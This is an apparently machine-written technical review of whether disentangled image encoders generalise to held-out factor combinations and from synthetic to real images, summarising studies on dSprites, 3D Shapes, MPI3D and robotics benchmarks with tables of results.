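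## What happened when disentangled models were tested on held-out combinations?

The theorems about encoders leave open how often ordinary training produces an encoder that fails. Between 2021 and 2023, several teams measured this on image datasets that contain every combination of their factors' values. The teams could therefore leave some combinations out of training and test on exactly those. Three datasets recur:

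- dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart, at various sizes, rotations and positions.
- 3D Shapes has 480,000 rendered pictures of an object in a room. The floor, the wall and the object each have their own hue, and the object's shape and size and the camera angle also vary.
- MPI3D is the earlier-mentioned set of real and simulated images, in which a robot arm holds an object.

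### Leaving out one combination or a whole range

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether VAEs could reconstruct images left out of training. In their easiest test on dSprites, they divided the range of each of the five factors into three parts, giving 3⁵ = 243 blocks of combinations, and left out one block, which contained small ellipses in one corner at certain rotations. A harder test left out every square in the right half of the image, at all sizes, rotations and vertical positions. Training still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest test left out every shape in the right half, so it tested new values of horizontal position rather than new combinations of familiar values.

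The models tested were an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β set to 8 and 12, and three versions of FactorVAE, which directly penalises dependence between the parts of the code. Every model could redraw the missing small ellipses, but none could redraw the missing squares or pass the hardest test. How disentangled a model was did not affect which tests it passed, only the kind of mistakes it made. Models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape seen there in training.

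The pattern was the same on 3D Shapes, where training left out oblong objects in half of the hues. The models occasionally succeeded, mostly when the new colour was close to a familiar one. For example, they did better on cyan oblongs than on magenta ones, and training had included oblongs in green, which is close to cyan. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by overall similarity to the training images and do not use the code's structure.

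The team also trained a decoder alone, giving it the true factors instead of a learned code. Like the networks that drew bumps at given coordinates, it failed on the missing squares. Its average error on the test images was still lower than that of the full models, so the average did not show that it drew the wrong thing.

Training a model to redraw pictures may do little to make it learn how factors combine, so the team designed a task that requires this. The model receives two pictures and an instruction, such as "shape", and must draw the first picture with the shape of the second. The models learned quite disentangled codes and solved the task in training, but the results on left-out images hardly changed. The errors in the table are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

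| Left out of training | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on left-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of combinations | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| All combinations of some values of two factors | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A range of values of one factor | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

### Separating the encoder's errors from the decoder's

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether the encoder or the decoder caused such mistakes. They used the two-picture task again because it produces highly disentangled codes. For each factor, they found the part of the code that predicted it best, then plotted these parts for two factors against each other. In a good model, the training images form a grid with one cluster for each pair of values. If the encoder generalises, images of the left-out pairs fall in the empty cells of that grid.

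Disentangled models mostly failed to generalise to held-out combinations. On dSprites, when training left out squares on the right, the codes for those images shifted so far that they overlapped with the codes of training images. The same happened on 3D Shapes when training left out pill-shaped objects in half of the hues. On MPI3D, when training left out cylinders at half of the positions along one axis of the arm, the shift was smaller, but the codes were more scattered than in training. The reconstructed images usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape.

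These encoders were trained together with their decoders, so a flawed decoder could still have caused the bad codes. One experiment removed the decoder and trained the encoder, with labels, to output the true factor values. The codes of new combinations were again scattered and shifted towards those of combinations seen in training.

A second experiment kept a decoder but tested only the encoder. The team first trained a full model on all of dSprites and checked that its code was disentangled. They then froze the decoder, attached a new encoder, and trained the encoder to reconstruct images from a set with no squares on the right. The decoder could draw those squares if it received the correct code, so any failure had to come from the encoder. The encoder misplaced the codes of the missing squares, and most of the reconstructed squares were wrong.

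Together with the decoder that failed on true factors in 2021, this means that each half of the network can fail even when the other half gets everything it needs. The evidence about the encoder comes mostly from plots of typical models that had reached a very high degree of disentanglement. These plots show that a well-disentangled encoder can fail on new combinations, but not how often.

### Factors that share pixels

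All of these failures involved shape, which affects the same pixels as position or object colour. Floor hue and wall hue affect different pixels, so an encoder can infer each from a separate part of the image. Montero and colleagues predicted that models would generalise when factors were separated this way. To test this, they held out some pairings of floor and wall hue on 3D Shapes, and cylinders and spheres in front of a salmon background on MPI3D.

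All the errors in the table are for one type of model, a Wasserstein autoencoder. This relative of the VAE requires the codes of all images together to match the target distribution, rather than each image's code. The errors can be compared within a row but not between datasets.

| Dataset | Left-out combination | Same pixels? | Error in training | Error on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
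| dSprites | Squares on the right | Yes | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| 3D Shapes | Pills in half of the hues | Yes | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| 3D Shapes | Some floor hues with some wall hues | No | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders at half of the arm's positions on one axis | Yes | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres on salmon | No | 1.7 | 2.5 |

One version of the model learned how to blend the two pictures' codes. Its error on new floor and wall pairings was only 6.4, compared with 5.1 in training, and the plots showed the new codes in the right places.

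The amount of missing data does not explain the difference, at least on MPI3D. The tests there used four of the object shapes, so leaving out two shapes on one of three backgrounds removed a sixth of the combinations. The models did worse when one shape was left out at half of the positions, which removed only an eighth. Brady and colleagues' results with rendered animals show a similar contrast, although Wiedemer and colleagues' codes lost some accuracy even without overlap.

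Encoders do not always fail when factors affect the same pixels, either. A circle's horizontal and vertical positions jointly determine every pixel of the picture, yet an encoder trained without circles in a central patch still placed the missing circles correctly. The model used the Spatial Broadcast Decoder, which earlier work had credited with good generalisation. Its error was 158 on the missing circles and 116 in training. When the gap was in a corner, the error on the missing circles was 4,313, compared with 114 in training. A model can interpolate across a central gap because it has seen circles on all sides of it. In another test, triangles and squares replaced the circles, and one shape was left out of the central patch. The encoder misplaced the codes for the missing images.

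Montero and colleagues also tried two models with more suitable structure. One had a separate, discrete code for categories such as shape. It failed on the missing squares, although its code was not well disentangled to begin with. The other learned the transformations that relate images to each other. It succeeded on floor and wall hues but failed on the pills.

### New combinations compared with new values

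Schott and colleagues tested the encoder directly by scoring how well a network predicts the true factors from an image. They trained more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds. Four kinds first learned a code, either without labels or from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, and a small network then learned to predict the factors from the frozen code. Ten learned the factors directly from labels, and the other three did so after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

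About 30% of each dataset was available for training. To test new combinations on MPI3D, the models were trained on the images in which the arm was in the first six of its 40 positions on at least one of two axes, which is 1 − (34/40)² ≈ 28% of the images. Every position on each axis occurs in training, but a test image can be far from any training image. This gap is much larger than a missing block of small ellipses. The table gives R² on the real images of MPI3D.

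| Model | Random split | New combinations | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, no labels | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| PCL, trained on image pairs | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Convolutional network, labels | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| DenseNet, labels | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, labels | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained, then labels | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

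Labels helped but did not solve the problem. On new combinations, the networks that learned from labels without pretraining scored between 0.04 and 0.46, while the best of the four methods that learned a code first scored 0.11. Pretraining greatly improved the ResNet-50's extrapolation but did not help it on new combinations. Scores were similar on simulated images of the same scenes, so the difficulty does not come from using real photographs. Schott and colleagues suspect that geometry is the cause, since the arm rotates in three dimensions and hides parts of objects.

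No kind of change was always the hardest. On dSprites, the plain convolutional network scored 0.33 on new combinations, 0.83 on interpolation and 0.58 on extrapolation. On 3D Shapes, it scored 1.00, 0.97 and 0.49 on the same three tests. The new combinations on 3D Shapes involved the hues of the floor, wall and object and the camera angle, but not shape. Since the hues occupy mostly separate and fixed regions, the high score fits the idea that factors are easy to recombine when they do not share pixels.

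Some models also succeeded on factors that share pixels. Many rotations in dSprites are ambiguous, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. With rotations limited to less than 90 degrees, a DenseNet scored 0.98 on new combinations, and a convolutional network that also receives each pixel's coordinates scored 0.99. The plain convolutional network scored 0.53 and the β-VAE 0.04. So an architecture that suits the data can remove the failure without a decoder. But the network with pixel coordinates scored only 0.28 on new combinations in MPI3D.

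When only one factor took a value absent from training, the networks still predicted the other factors almost as well as usual. Their predictions for the unfamiliar factor moved towards that factor's training average. Different architectures made similar mistakes.

To check the readout, the team trained the same small network on the true factors, in some runs with their signs reversed. It scored at least 0.99 on every kind of split. The readout would therefore have worked if the encoders had recovered the factors up to order and sign. It could still make errors on codes that differ from the true factors in more complicated ways.

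### Reading the code instead of the redrawn picture

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, argue against judging a code by the image a decoder produces from it. A bad image may result from a poor decoder, and a good image is weak evidence of a good code because a network that copied its input would also reproduce it well. They add that pixel error is a poor measure of image quality. The blobs in the 2021 study illustrate this. A grey pixel with value 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether the true pixel is black or white, while a sharp but misplaced edge has an error of 1 at each wrong pixel. A model that draws a sharp heart in place of a square can therefore score worse than one that draws a blur.

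The objection applies to the 2021 study by Montero and colleagues and much less to their 2022 study, which examined the codes themselves. Mahon and colleagues proposed a more systematic test. They chose one shape and one size, removed every image that had both, trained the model on the rest, and froze it. They then trained a small network to predict shape and size from the codes of the training images, and tested it on the removed images. They repeated this for five pairs of values on dSprites, eight on 3D Shapes and six on MPI3D.

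The table shows the β-VAE's accuracies, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Accuracies below guessing are also set to 0.

| Dataset | Factor | Random test images | New shape-size pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 82.4 | 0.0 |
| dSprites | Size | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| 3D Shapes | Shape | 96.3 | 33.0 |
| 3D Shapes | Size | 96.9 | 67.7 |
| MPI3D | Shape | 90.5 | 89.0 |
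| MPI3D | Size | 77.4 | 3.7 |

So the failure remains when the test doesn't use a decoder. It also looks more specific than it did in the redrawn pictures, because on two of the three datasets one factor collapses while the other is almost unaffected. A fully supervised model, which assigns each factor its own group of numbers in the code, did no better. It was close to perfect on random test images of dSprites and 3D Shapes but at or near chance on new pairs.

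The collapse of size on MPI3D may be due to the dataset having only two sizes. If small cylinders are removed, for example, every remaining cylinder is large, so the rule "a cylinder is large" always holds in training.

Either the encoder or the readout could have learned this rule. Mahon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a linear readout, which they argued could not learn such a relationship. It did even worse overall, so they concluded that the readout does not cause the failure. This control is weakened by the linear readout's poor results in their ordinary tests. On dSprites, a linear readout of the β-VAE's code averaged only 46% accuracy across all factors, compared with 89% for the small network. A linear readout that does poorly on ordinary images will probably do poorly on new combinations whatever the encoder does. The plots by Montero and colleagues, and their encoder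 trained to output the factors directly, are better evidence that the encoder causes the failure.

### Do disentanglement scores predict success?

Mahon and colleagues also argue that the usual disentanglement scores can rate an entangled code highly. Most scores start by matching each factor to the part of the code that is most informative about it, and they can match two factors to the same part. Suppose that one part of a code is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for the other two pairings. It predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. If the rest of the code is noise, a typical score matches this part to both factors. Matching all factors at once and requiring a different part for each avoids this. Montero and colleagues had already done this to choose the parts for their 2022 plots.

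The other flaw is that a score that checks the parts of the code one at a time misses information spread over several parts. For example, if a factor is 1 exactly when two parts differ, neither part alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it. Mahon and colleagues therefore propose two scores that measure how accurately a factor can be predicted from its matched part alone and how much accuracy drops when a network loses access to that part. On 3D Shapes, removing the matched part lowered accuracy for the β-VAE by only 8 points, so the rest of the code still contained most of the information.

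Better scores might settle whether disentanglement helps with new combinations, a question on which the studies disagree.

| Study | Measure of success on new combinations | Relation to disentanglement scores |
|---|---|---|
| Montero and colleagues, 2021 | Error of the redrawn picture | None |
| Schott and colleagues | R² of a small network reading the code | Positive on average (correlation 0.63) |
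| Xu and colleagues | Linear readout trained on few labels | None, or negative |
| Mahon and colleagues | Accuracy of a small network reading the code | Positive (0.11 to 0.57 for existing scores, 0.85 for their best one) |

Xu and colleagues trained on a random 10% of the combinations in dSprites and on MPI3D's real images, so most test images probably had fairly close neighbours in training. They compared β-VAEs and a variant that penalises only the dependence between parts of the code. Raising β generally raised the disentanglement scores, especially on dSprites, but made the readouts worse on new combinations. The best setting was usually β = 0, which removes the penalty.

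Readouts trained on the layer just before the bottleneck (the narrow layer that holds the code), or on a layer just after it, often gave better results than readouts trained on the code. At β = 0, the earlier layer was better for quantities such as position, and the later one was better for shape. With a large β, the earlier layer was best.

A large β also makes the code lose information, which lowers the score on both familiar and new images. This would explain why the layer before the bottleneck does best when β is large. It cannot explain the advantage of the later layer, which contains no extra information about the image because the network computes it from the code. In that case, the code must have held the information in a form that a linear readout could not use.

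Xu and colleagues got better results from a different kind of bottleneck, in which the encoder outputs a short message of discrete symbols and the decoder processes them one by one. On dSprites, readouts from the layer after this message beat those from all the other models when trained on only 100 or 500 labels. On MPI3D, the lead over a plain autoencoder grew when the team halved the number of unlabelled training images. The team notes that both datasets are simple and that it kept the network architecture fixed.

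The studies in the table disagree partly because they varied different things. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty, which changes both disentanglement and the amount of information in the code. Schott and colleagues and Mahon and colleagues compared different methods and datasets. Mahon and colleagues also say that the correlations within dSprites and within MPI3D are uninformative, because accuracy on new combinations in those datasets was close to guessing. Their positive result therefore depends on 3D Shapes and on differences between datasets. Their best score is also higher when a code is accurate about a factor, which any readout needs. None of the four studies shows that making a code more disentangled causes it to generalise better.

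### Correlated factors

Leaving combinations out is an extreme form of correlation. Montero and colleagues checked whether the models failed only because squares were rarer than the other shapes. They repeated the tests with every shape equally frequent, and the codes were again highly disentangled, but the models still failed. Equal frequencies do not remove the correlation between shape and position, though. If there are equal numbers of squares, ellipses and hearts, and squares appear only on the left, half of the objects on the left are squares, compared with a third without the rebalancing.

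Milder correlations also affect the code. Träuble and colleagues trained unsupervised disentanglement models on datasets with correlated factors. Schott and colleagues report that the codes reflected the correlation, even though the training objectives pushed the parts of the code towards independence. This agrees with a theorem by Träuble and colleagues.

*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports a similar effect on 3D Shapes, in models trained on images where certain shapes were paired with certain colours. Given a new pairing, the baseline models mostly reproduced the colour reasonably well, but often drew the shape that had been paired with that colour in training. Similarly, in the tests by Montero and colleagues, the models usually kept the hue of a pill and changed its shape. A network can infer hue from almost any pixel of the object, while shape depends on the arrangement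 of many pixels.

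## Does a code learned on synthetic images hold for real ones?

The tests with held-out squares and pills used new images from the same renderer or camera as the training images. Moving from synthetic images to photographs changes almost every pixel value, even when every factor has a value seen in training.

Suppose an encoder learns about the two lamps from simulated images of a dark room, then receives images from a real room where daylight adds 0.3 to every sensor reading. The plain encoder [*x*₁, *x*₃], which handled the unseen pair of lamps correctly, returns (1.3, 0.3) instead of (1, 0) when only lamp 1 is on. The theorems about new combinations do not cover this case, because they assume that the same generator produces both the familiar and the new images. An additive decoder trained in the dark room is also wrong, because its image of lamp 1 lacks the daylight.

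Changes much smaller than the step to photographs can badly damage a code. In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) trained encoders on dSprites, froze them, and gave them altered versions of the same pictures, in which a person can still easily see where the sprite is. A classifier then predicted the sprite's horizontal position, one of 32 values, from the code. It was right 76.3% of the time when the sprites were coloured, but only 17.8% when they stayed white and random noise filled the background. Guessing would give 3.1%.

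Daylight and noise damage the code in different ways. Daylight adds 0.3 to both parts of every code, so each part still follows its own lamp, and a readout trained on a few real images would learn to subtract the 0.3. Dapueto and colleagues had already trained their classifier on the codes of noisy sprites, so it could have learned a similar correction, but most of the information about position was either missing from the code or in a form the classifier could not use.

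### Three procedures called transfer

Studies use the word "transfer" for three procedures:

- Reusing settings: researchers find the training method and settings that work best on synthetic images, then use them to train a new encoder on real images.
- Applying a frozen encoder: an encoder trained on synthetic images encodes real images without any change.
- Fine-tuning: an encoder trained on synthetic images continues its training on real ones, usually without labels.

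Only applying the frozen encoder to real images tests whether the code learned on synthetic ones holds. Reusing settings doesn't transfer the code, and fine-tuning may replace it with a new one.

Studies of frozen encoders also differ in how they train the readout. Training it on the codes of real images tests whether those codes still contain the information. Training it on synthetic images and then applying it to real ones also tests whether the same code values still correspond to the same factor values. The lamp encoder in daylight would pass the first test but fail the second.

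### Renderings and photographs of the same robot arm

*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* compares two of these procedures on MPI3D, a dataset with a photograph and two renderings of each of 1,036,800 scenes. The scenes combine six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three background colours, three camera heights and 40 positions on each of the robot arm's two axes. One set of renderings is deliberately simple. The other uses the design files used to build the equipment, and is so realistic that only small details, such as a crack in the floor, distinguish it from the photographs.

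The team trained 270 models, running six unsupervised methods with five settings and three random seeds on each of the three datasets. One of its scores, the mutual information gap (MIG), measures how much more information the most informative part of the code carries about a factor than the second most informative part. When tested on photographs, frozen encoders trained on either kind of rendering did clearly worse than encoders trained on photographs. The team reports these scores as plots and warns that they vary a lot between runs.

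The redrawn images suggest which factors survived. Models trained on the simple renderings failed completely on photographs. Models trained on the realistic ones almost always drew the correct background colour, arm position and camera height, but often got the object wrong. The surviving factors are those that change the most pixels. Even without a change of domain, the best models struggled to distinguish shapes such as cones and pyramids, and colours such as olive and brown.

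Reusing settings worked better. The team picked the model that did best in simulation and checked how often its settings beat those of a randomly chosen model on photographs. This happened 72% of the time with the realistic renderings and 78% with the simple ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This partly avoids Locatello and colleagues' problem of identifying good runs without labels, because simulated images come with labels. The realistic renderings had no advantage here, although with three seeds per setting, the six-point difference is weak evidence that simple ones are better.

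Good results in simulation do not always carry over to real images, even when the method is retrained on them. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested whether methods could recover five factors from camera images of a light tunnel: the brightness of its red, green and blue light and the angles of its two polarising filters. They also trained a small network to imitate the camera's images without the noise. One method's estimates had an average correlation of 0.891 with the true values on the imitation images and 0.285 on the real ones. Two other methods mostly failed on both. A network trained with labels could recover all five factors from the real images, so the information was there. Gamella and colleagues blame the noise, since the method assumes that the same factors always produce the same image.

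### Shifts that the encoder had covered and shifts that it had not

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* shows more precisely where a frozen encoder stops working. Its images show a three-jointed robot finger next to a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's rotation, colour and two position coordinates. The grid of factor values has about 2.9 billion combinations, but only 1.52 billion are physically possible, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The dataset contains one million simulated images and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real device, taken from the same viewpoint.

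The team trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half without labels and half on pairs of images that differ in a single factor. Those trained without labels learned entangled codes, while many of those trained on pairs separated the factors almost perfectly. The team then froze each encoder and trained a separate readout for each factor.

The encoders' training images contained only eight of the twelve cube colours, so the team could test the readouts on colours new to the readout but familiar to the encoder, and on images new to both.

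| Readout's training images | Test images | New to the encoder? | Did more disentangled codes give lower errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | Cubes in the other seven colours | No | Yes |
| Cubes in four of the eight colours | Cubes in the other four | No | Yes |
| Cubes in all eight colours | Simulated cubes in four new colours | Yes | Somewhat |
| Cubes in all eight colours | Photographs | Yes | Hardly |

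The errors are averages over all factors except cube colour. In the first two tests, the most disentangled codes nearly always gave very low errors. If colour has its own part of the code, a readout for position can ignore that part, so a new colour does not affect its predictions. The benefit was large for decision-tree readouts, which use one part of the code at a time, and mild for small neural networks, which can untangle a mixed code themselves.

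In the last two tests, the encoder itself received unfamiliar images. Its near-perfect separation of the factors in simulation was then a poor predictor of its performance, especially on photographs. So a disentangled code helps the readout generalise, but does much less to help the encoder produce the right code in a new domain.

Adding noise to the training images helped the encoder more. Half of the models were trained on images with fine speckle and coarse grey patches, which roughly imitate the uneven lighting of the real device. The noise clearly lowered the errors on new colours and on photographs, but made no difference on colours from the training set. With noise in training, the readouts located the cube in photographs with an average error below 5% of its range on each axis, or about 1 cm out of 22 cm. Always guessing the middle would give an error of about 25% if the positions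 were evenly spread. The errors for the other factors varied widely, so the good result for position does not mean the whole code transferred.

### Which factors kept their own part of the code

The photographs in both of these studies came from a device that the simulation copied. Dapueto and colleagues tried the harder case, in which the real images show different things from the synthetic ones. They trained 20 encoders on each source dataset, each with a code of ten numbers, using pairs of images that differ in one factor. The synthetic sources included dSprites, a coloured version of it, and 3D Shapes. One real target was COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable against a black background. The team added rotated and resized copies of these photographs. The other target was RGB-D Objects, which shows household objects with clutter and varied backgrounds.

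Their score, OMES, also uses pairs of images that differ in one factor. If a part of the code ignores that factor, it has similar values for both images in each pair, so these values are highly correlated across pairs. If the part encodes the factor, the correlation drops. OMES therefore uses one minus the size of the correlation to measure how strongly a part responds to a factor. It puts these numbers in a table with a row for each part and a column for each factor, then compares the table with an ideal one in which each part responds to only one factor. Half of the score penalises parts that respond to several factors, and the other half penalises factors that are spread over several parts.

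The team also trained classifiers to predict each factor of the target images from the whole code or from the single part that OMES linked most strongly to that factor. If a factor has kept its own part, that part should do about as well as the whole code. The table gives accuracies in per cent for encoders transferred from coloured dSprites to COIL-100.

| Factor | Guessing | Whole code, frozen | One part, frozen | Whole code, fine-tuned | One part, fine-tuned |
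|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (100 values) | 1.0 | 23.3 | 13.4 | 44.2 | 13.5 |
| Turntable angle (72) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Rotation in the image (18) | 5.6 | 34.6 | 11.5 | 47.8 | 13.4 |
| Size (9) | 11.1 | 38.6 | 33.2 | 46.2 | 30.0 |

Information about size stayed mostly in a single number, which accounted for 22 of the 27 points by which the whole code beat guessing. For rotation, a single number accounted for only 6 of 29 points, so most of that information was spread over the code. The turntable angle did not transfer at all, which is unsurprising because flat sprites cannot turn in depth. Starting from 3D Shapes, whose scenes have some depth, did not help either.

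Fine-tuning added information without restoring the separation. It raised average accuracy from 24.5% to 34.9% for the whole code, but accuracy for single parts barely changed, from an average of 14.9% to 14.6%. With a neural network as the classifier, fine-tuning raised object recognition from the whole code from 46.9% to 88.0%, while recognition from one part went from 20.8% to 20.2%.

Dapueto and colleagues conclude that "some level of disentanglement" survives the move to real images, but the MIG scores suggest that the level is low. The average MIG was 34.0% when frozen encoders were transferred from dSprites to coloured sprites, but between 1.7% and 5.1% for transfers from synthetic images to photographs. Fine-tuning changed the photograph scores by at most 2.2 points.

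If every part of the code responded fully to every factor, the half of OMES that penalises overlap would equal one divided by the number of factors. That baseline is 25% for COIL-100, where the encoders from synthetic sources scored 32% to 38%, and 33% for RGB-D Objects, where they scored 34% to 36%. By this measure, the code for the cluttered RGB-D photographs was hardly better separated than a completely mixed one. With coloured dSprites as the source, a classifier could still name the object category from the whole code 86.4% of the time, but the dataset had only one object per category, so the classifier was recognising objects it had seen in training.

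The paper's tables do not quite match its claim that fine-tuning never does harm. In the example above, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of predicting size from one part of the code by 3.2 points. When the team trained on black-and-white silhouettes of the COIL-100 objects, fine-tuning on the colour photographs lowered the MIG from 5.6% to 2.1%. Starting from real images brought no general advantage over starting from synthetic ones.

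### Starting from pretrained features

More recent work often starts from a large network pretrained on photographs. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025), Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues gave their encoder features from DINO, a network trained on ImageNet without labels, instead of pixels. They trained the encoder on textured sprites and transferred it to four sets of microscope images. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a small neural network that classified the images from the encoder's ten-number code. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy when it received all 768 DINO features instead.

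| Microscope images | Pixels, frozen | Pixels, fine-tuned | DINO features, frozen | DINO features, fine-tuned | No disentangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton, 10 classes | 71.9 | 75.5 | 77.5 | 94.6 | 99.5 |
| Plankton, 15 classes | 48.2 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 63.2 | 97.2 |
| Yeast, 4 classes | 59.9 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Human cells, 5 classes | 51.3 | 55.7 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 95.0 |

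The pretrained features helped on every dataset, especially after fine-tuning, but compressing them into a disentangled code still lowered scores by 5 to 34 points. Some of that loss comes from the size of the code, since ten numbers can hold less information than 768.

The microscope images have no factor labels, so the team measured disentanglement by running the fine-tuned encoders on the sprites again. With pixels as input, the MIG fell from 42.1% before fine-tuning to between 12.5% and 32.3% after it, depending on the target. With DINO features, it fell from 40.2% to between 31.3% and 38.3%. This shows that fine-tuning preserved the sprite code better in the encoders that used DINO features, but not that their codes for microscope images were disentangled. Some direct evidence comes from one plankton dataset, where the part of the code that encoded size in the sprites had a correlation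 of −0.91 with the organism's measured area. The part for colour had a correlation of −0.72 with the amount of red, and the match for shape was weaker.

Large pretrained encoders can also keep the information but change its scale. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained linear readouts on frozen features from DINOv3, a later model in the same family, and transferred them between two artificial worlds drawn in different styles. The predictions correlated with the true factors at 0.381 in one direction and 0.533 in the other, compared with less than 0.1 for networks with random weights. But R² was −58.8, because the features had a different scale in the new style. Rescaling the readout's output using half of the new images raised R² to 0.164 and 0.313. These scores are still low, even though neither style was photographic.

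Better results on synthetic images do not guarantee better results on real ones. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) studies SPEED+, a benchmark in which a model learns from synthetic images to estimate a spacecraft's orientation in real ones. With a frozen ImageNet encoder, tuning the readout reduced the error on synthetic images by another 0.10 radians but did not reduce it on real ones. Also training the encoder's last block of layers cut the error from 1.03 to 0.32 radians on synthetic images, from 1.99 to 1.53 on one set of real images, and from 1.76 to 1.17 on the other. A random guess would be wrong by about 2.2 radians on average, so an error of 1.17 radians, or 67 degrees, is still large.

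Robotics studies find similar gaps. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) compared seven frozen encoders on a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole. DINOv3 was slightly ahead of the others in simulation and far ahead on the real robot. The next two encoders succeeded in only 3.3% and 10.0% of 30 real-robot trials.

In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (2025), a frozen ImageNet classifier transferred poorly. Theia, which combines what several large vision models have learned, did better without fine-tuning. Even so, one system that used a frozen Theia encoder and learned by imitating recorded behaviour reached its goal on 87% of simulated routes but only 23% of real ones. Also training on situations that resulted from the robot's own actions greatly improved real-world performance and had little effect on performance in simulation. A wrong code therefore explains only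 part of the gap, because small steering errors also add up along a route.

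## Do large pretrained encoders avoid the failure?

The encoders that misplaced held-out squares and pills were each trained on a single small synthetic dataset, so perhaps they failed because they had too little training data. A set of hundreds of millions of web images shows penguins in many settings, so fewer combinations are new to a model trained on it. The model may also have learned a general way to handle new combinations.

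### The case for scale

A network that memorises combinations must grow exponentially with the number of parts in each one, while a network that learns each part once and a rule for joining them can stay much smaller. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, argue that the compositional solution therefore gains an advantage as the number of combinations grows, and tested this on artificial tasks.

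In a typical set-up, each task is to imitate a small network. Its weights are the sum of three matrices, called modules, drawn from a pool of 16 and each multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1. There are 560 possible trios, and varying the multipliers creates more tasks. An ordinary fully connected network receives an input vector and a description of the task, and must produce the small network's output. Training includes every module but leaves out many of the tasks.

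Scores on the left-out tasks rose with more training tasks and with larger networks. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a fully connected network can approximate every task in such a family to any chosen accuracy, with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

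These networks receive task descriptions rather than pictures, but some descriptions are entangled in much the same way as pixels. The table gives three R² scores. Two are for linear readouts of which modules a task uses, one from the description and one from the network's third hidden layer. The third is the network's own score on new tasks.

| Description of the task | Modules read from the description | Modules read from the hidden layer | Score on new tasks |
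|---|---|---|---|
| List of the modules' multipliers | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Example inputs and outputs only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A linear readout cannot recover the modules from the examples, but it recovers them well from the hidden layer, even for tasks left out of training. So a general-purpose network learned to separate the parts of an entangled input and kept doing so for new combinations. Li expected general networks to have trouble with this.

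The result depends on which combinations training covers. Networks failed if a module never occurred in training or if the modules fell into separate groups that never mixed. In the second case, different sets of modules can produce identical training data, which is the same identifiability problem that arises with generators. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few very rare ones lowered the scores noticeably, perhaps because a network can memorise the handful of tasks that contain them.

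Redhardt and colleagues note that their theorem shows that a good solution exists but doesn't show that training finds it. Their networks also received unlimited fresh inputs for each training task, and the true parts were known. For photographs, nobody has a complete list of the parts, so it is hard to tell whether a web dataset covers them well enough.

### Animals on new backgrounds

Brady and colleagues tested encoders on PUG, a set of photorealistic renderings in which every combination is known. It has 43,520 pictures of one or two animals, from 32 kinds, in one of ten settings. They divided it in three ways:

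- Background: the test pictures put animals in settings where training never showed them, such as a penguin in a desert.
- Texture: the test pictures give animals colours or textures that they never had in training, such as a blue elephant.
- Object: the test pictures show new pairs of animals, which never hide each other.

The encoder has two stages. A vision Transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes features for each. A smaller module, either another Transformer or Slot Attention, gathers these features into three slots of 64 numbers. In the supervised runs, the encoder learned from labels to name the animals and the background. In the unsupervised runs, it was trained as part of a VAE, and a linear readout then learned to name them from the slots of familiar pictures. An answer counts as correct only if both animals and the background are right. The table gives accuracy in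 per cent for encoders trained from scratch.

| Split | Share of pictures in training | Method | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 26% | Slot Attention, labels | 99.8 | 0.002 |
| Background | 26% | Transformer, labels | 100.0 | 0.008 |
| Background | 26% | Transformer, no labels | 99.9 | 7.9 |
| Texture | 63% | Slot Attention, labels | 99.9 | 53.2 |
| Texture | 63% | Transformer, labels | 100.0 | 64.8 |
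| Texture | 63% | Transformer, no labels | 100.0 | 56.3 |
| Object | 50% | Slot Attention, labels | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Object | 50% | Transformer, labels | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Object | 50% | Transformer, no labels | 99.9 | 99.9 |

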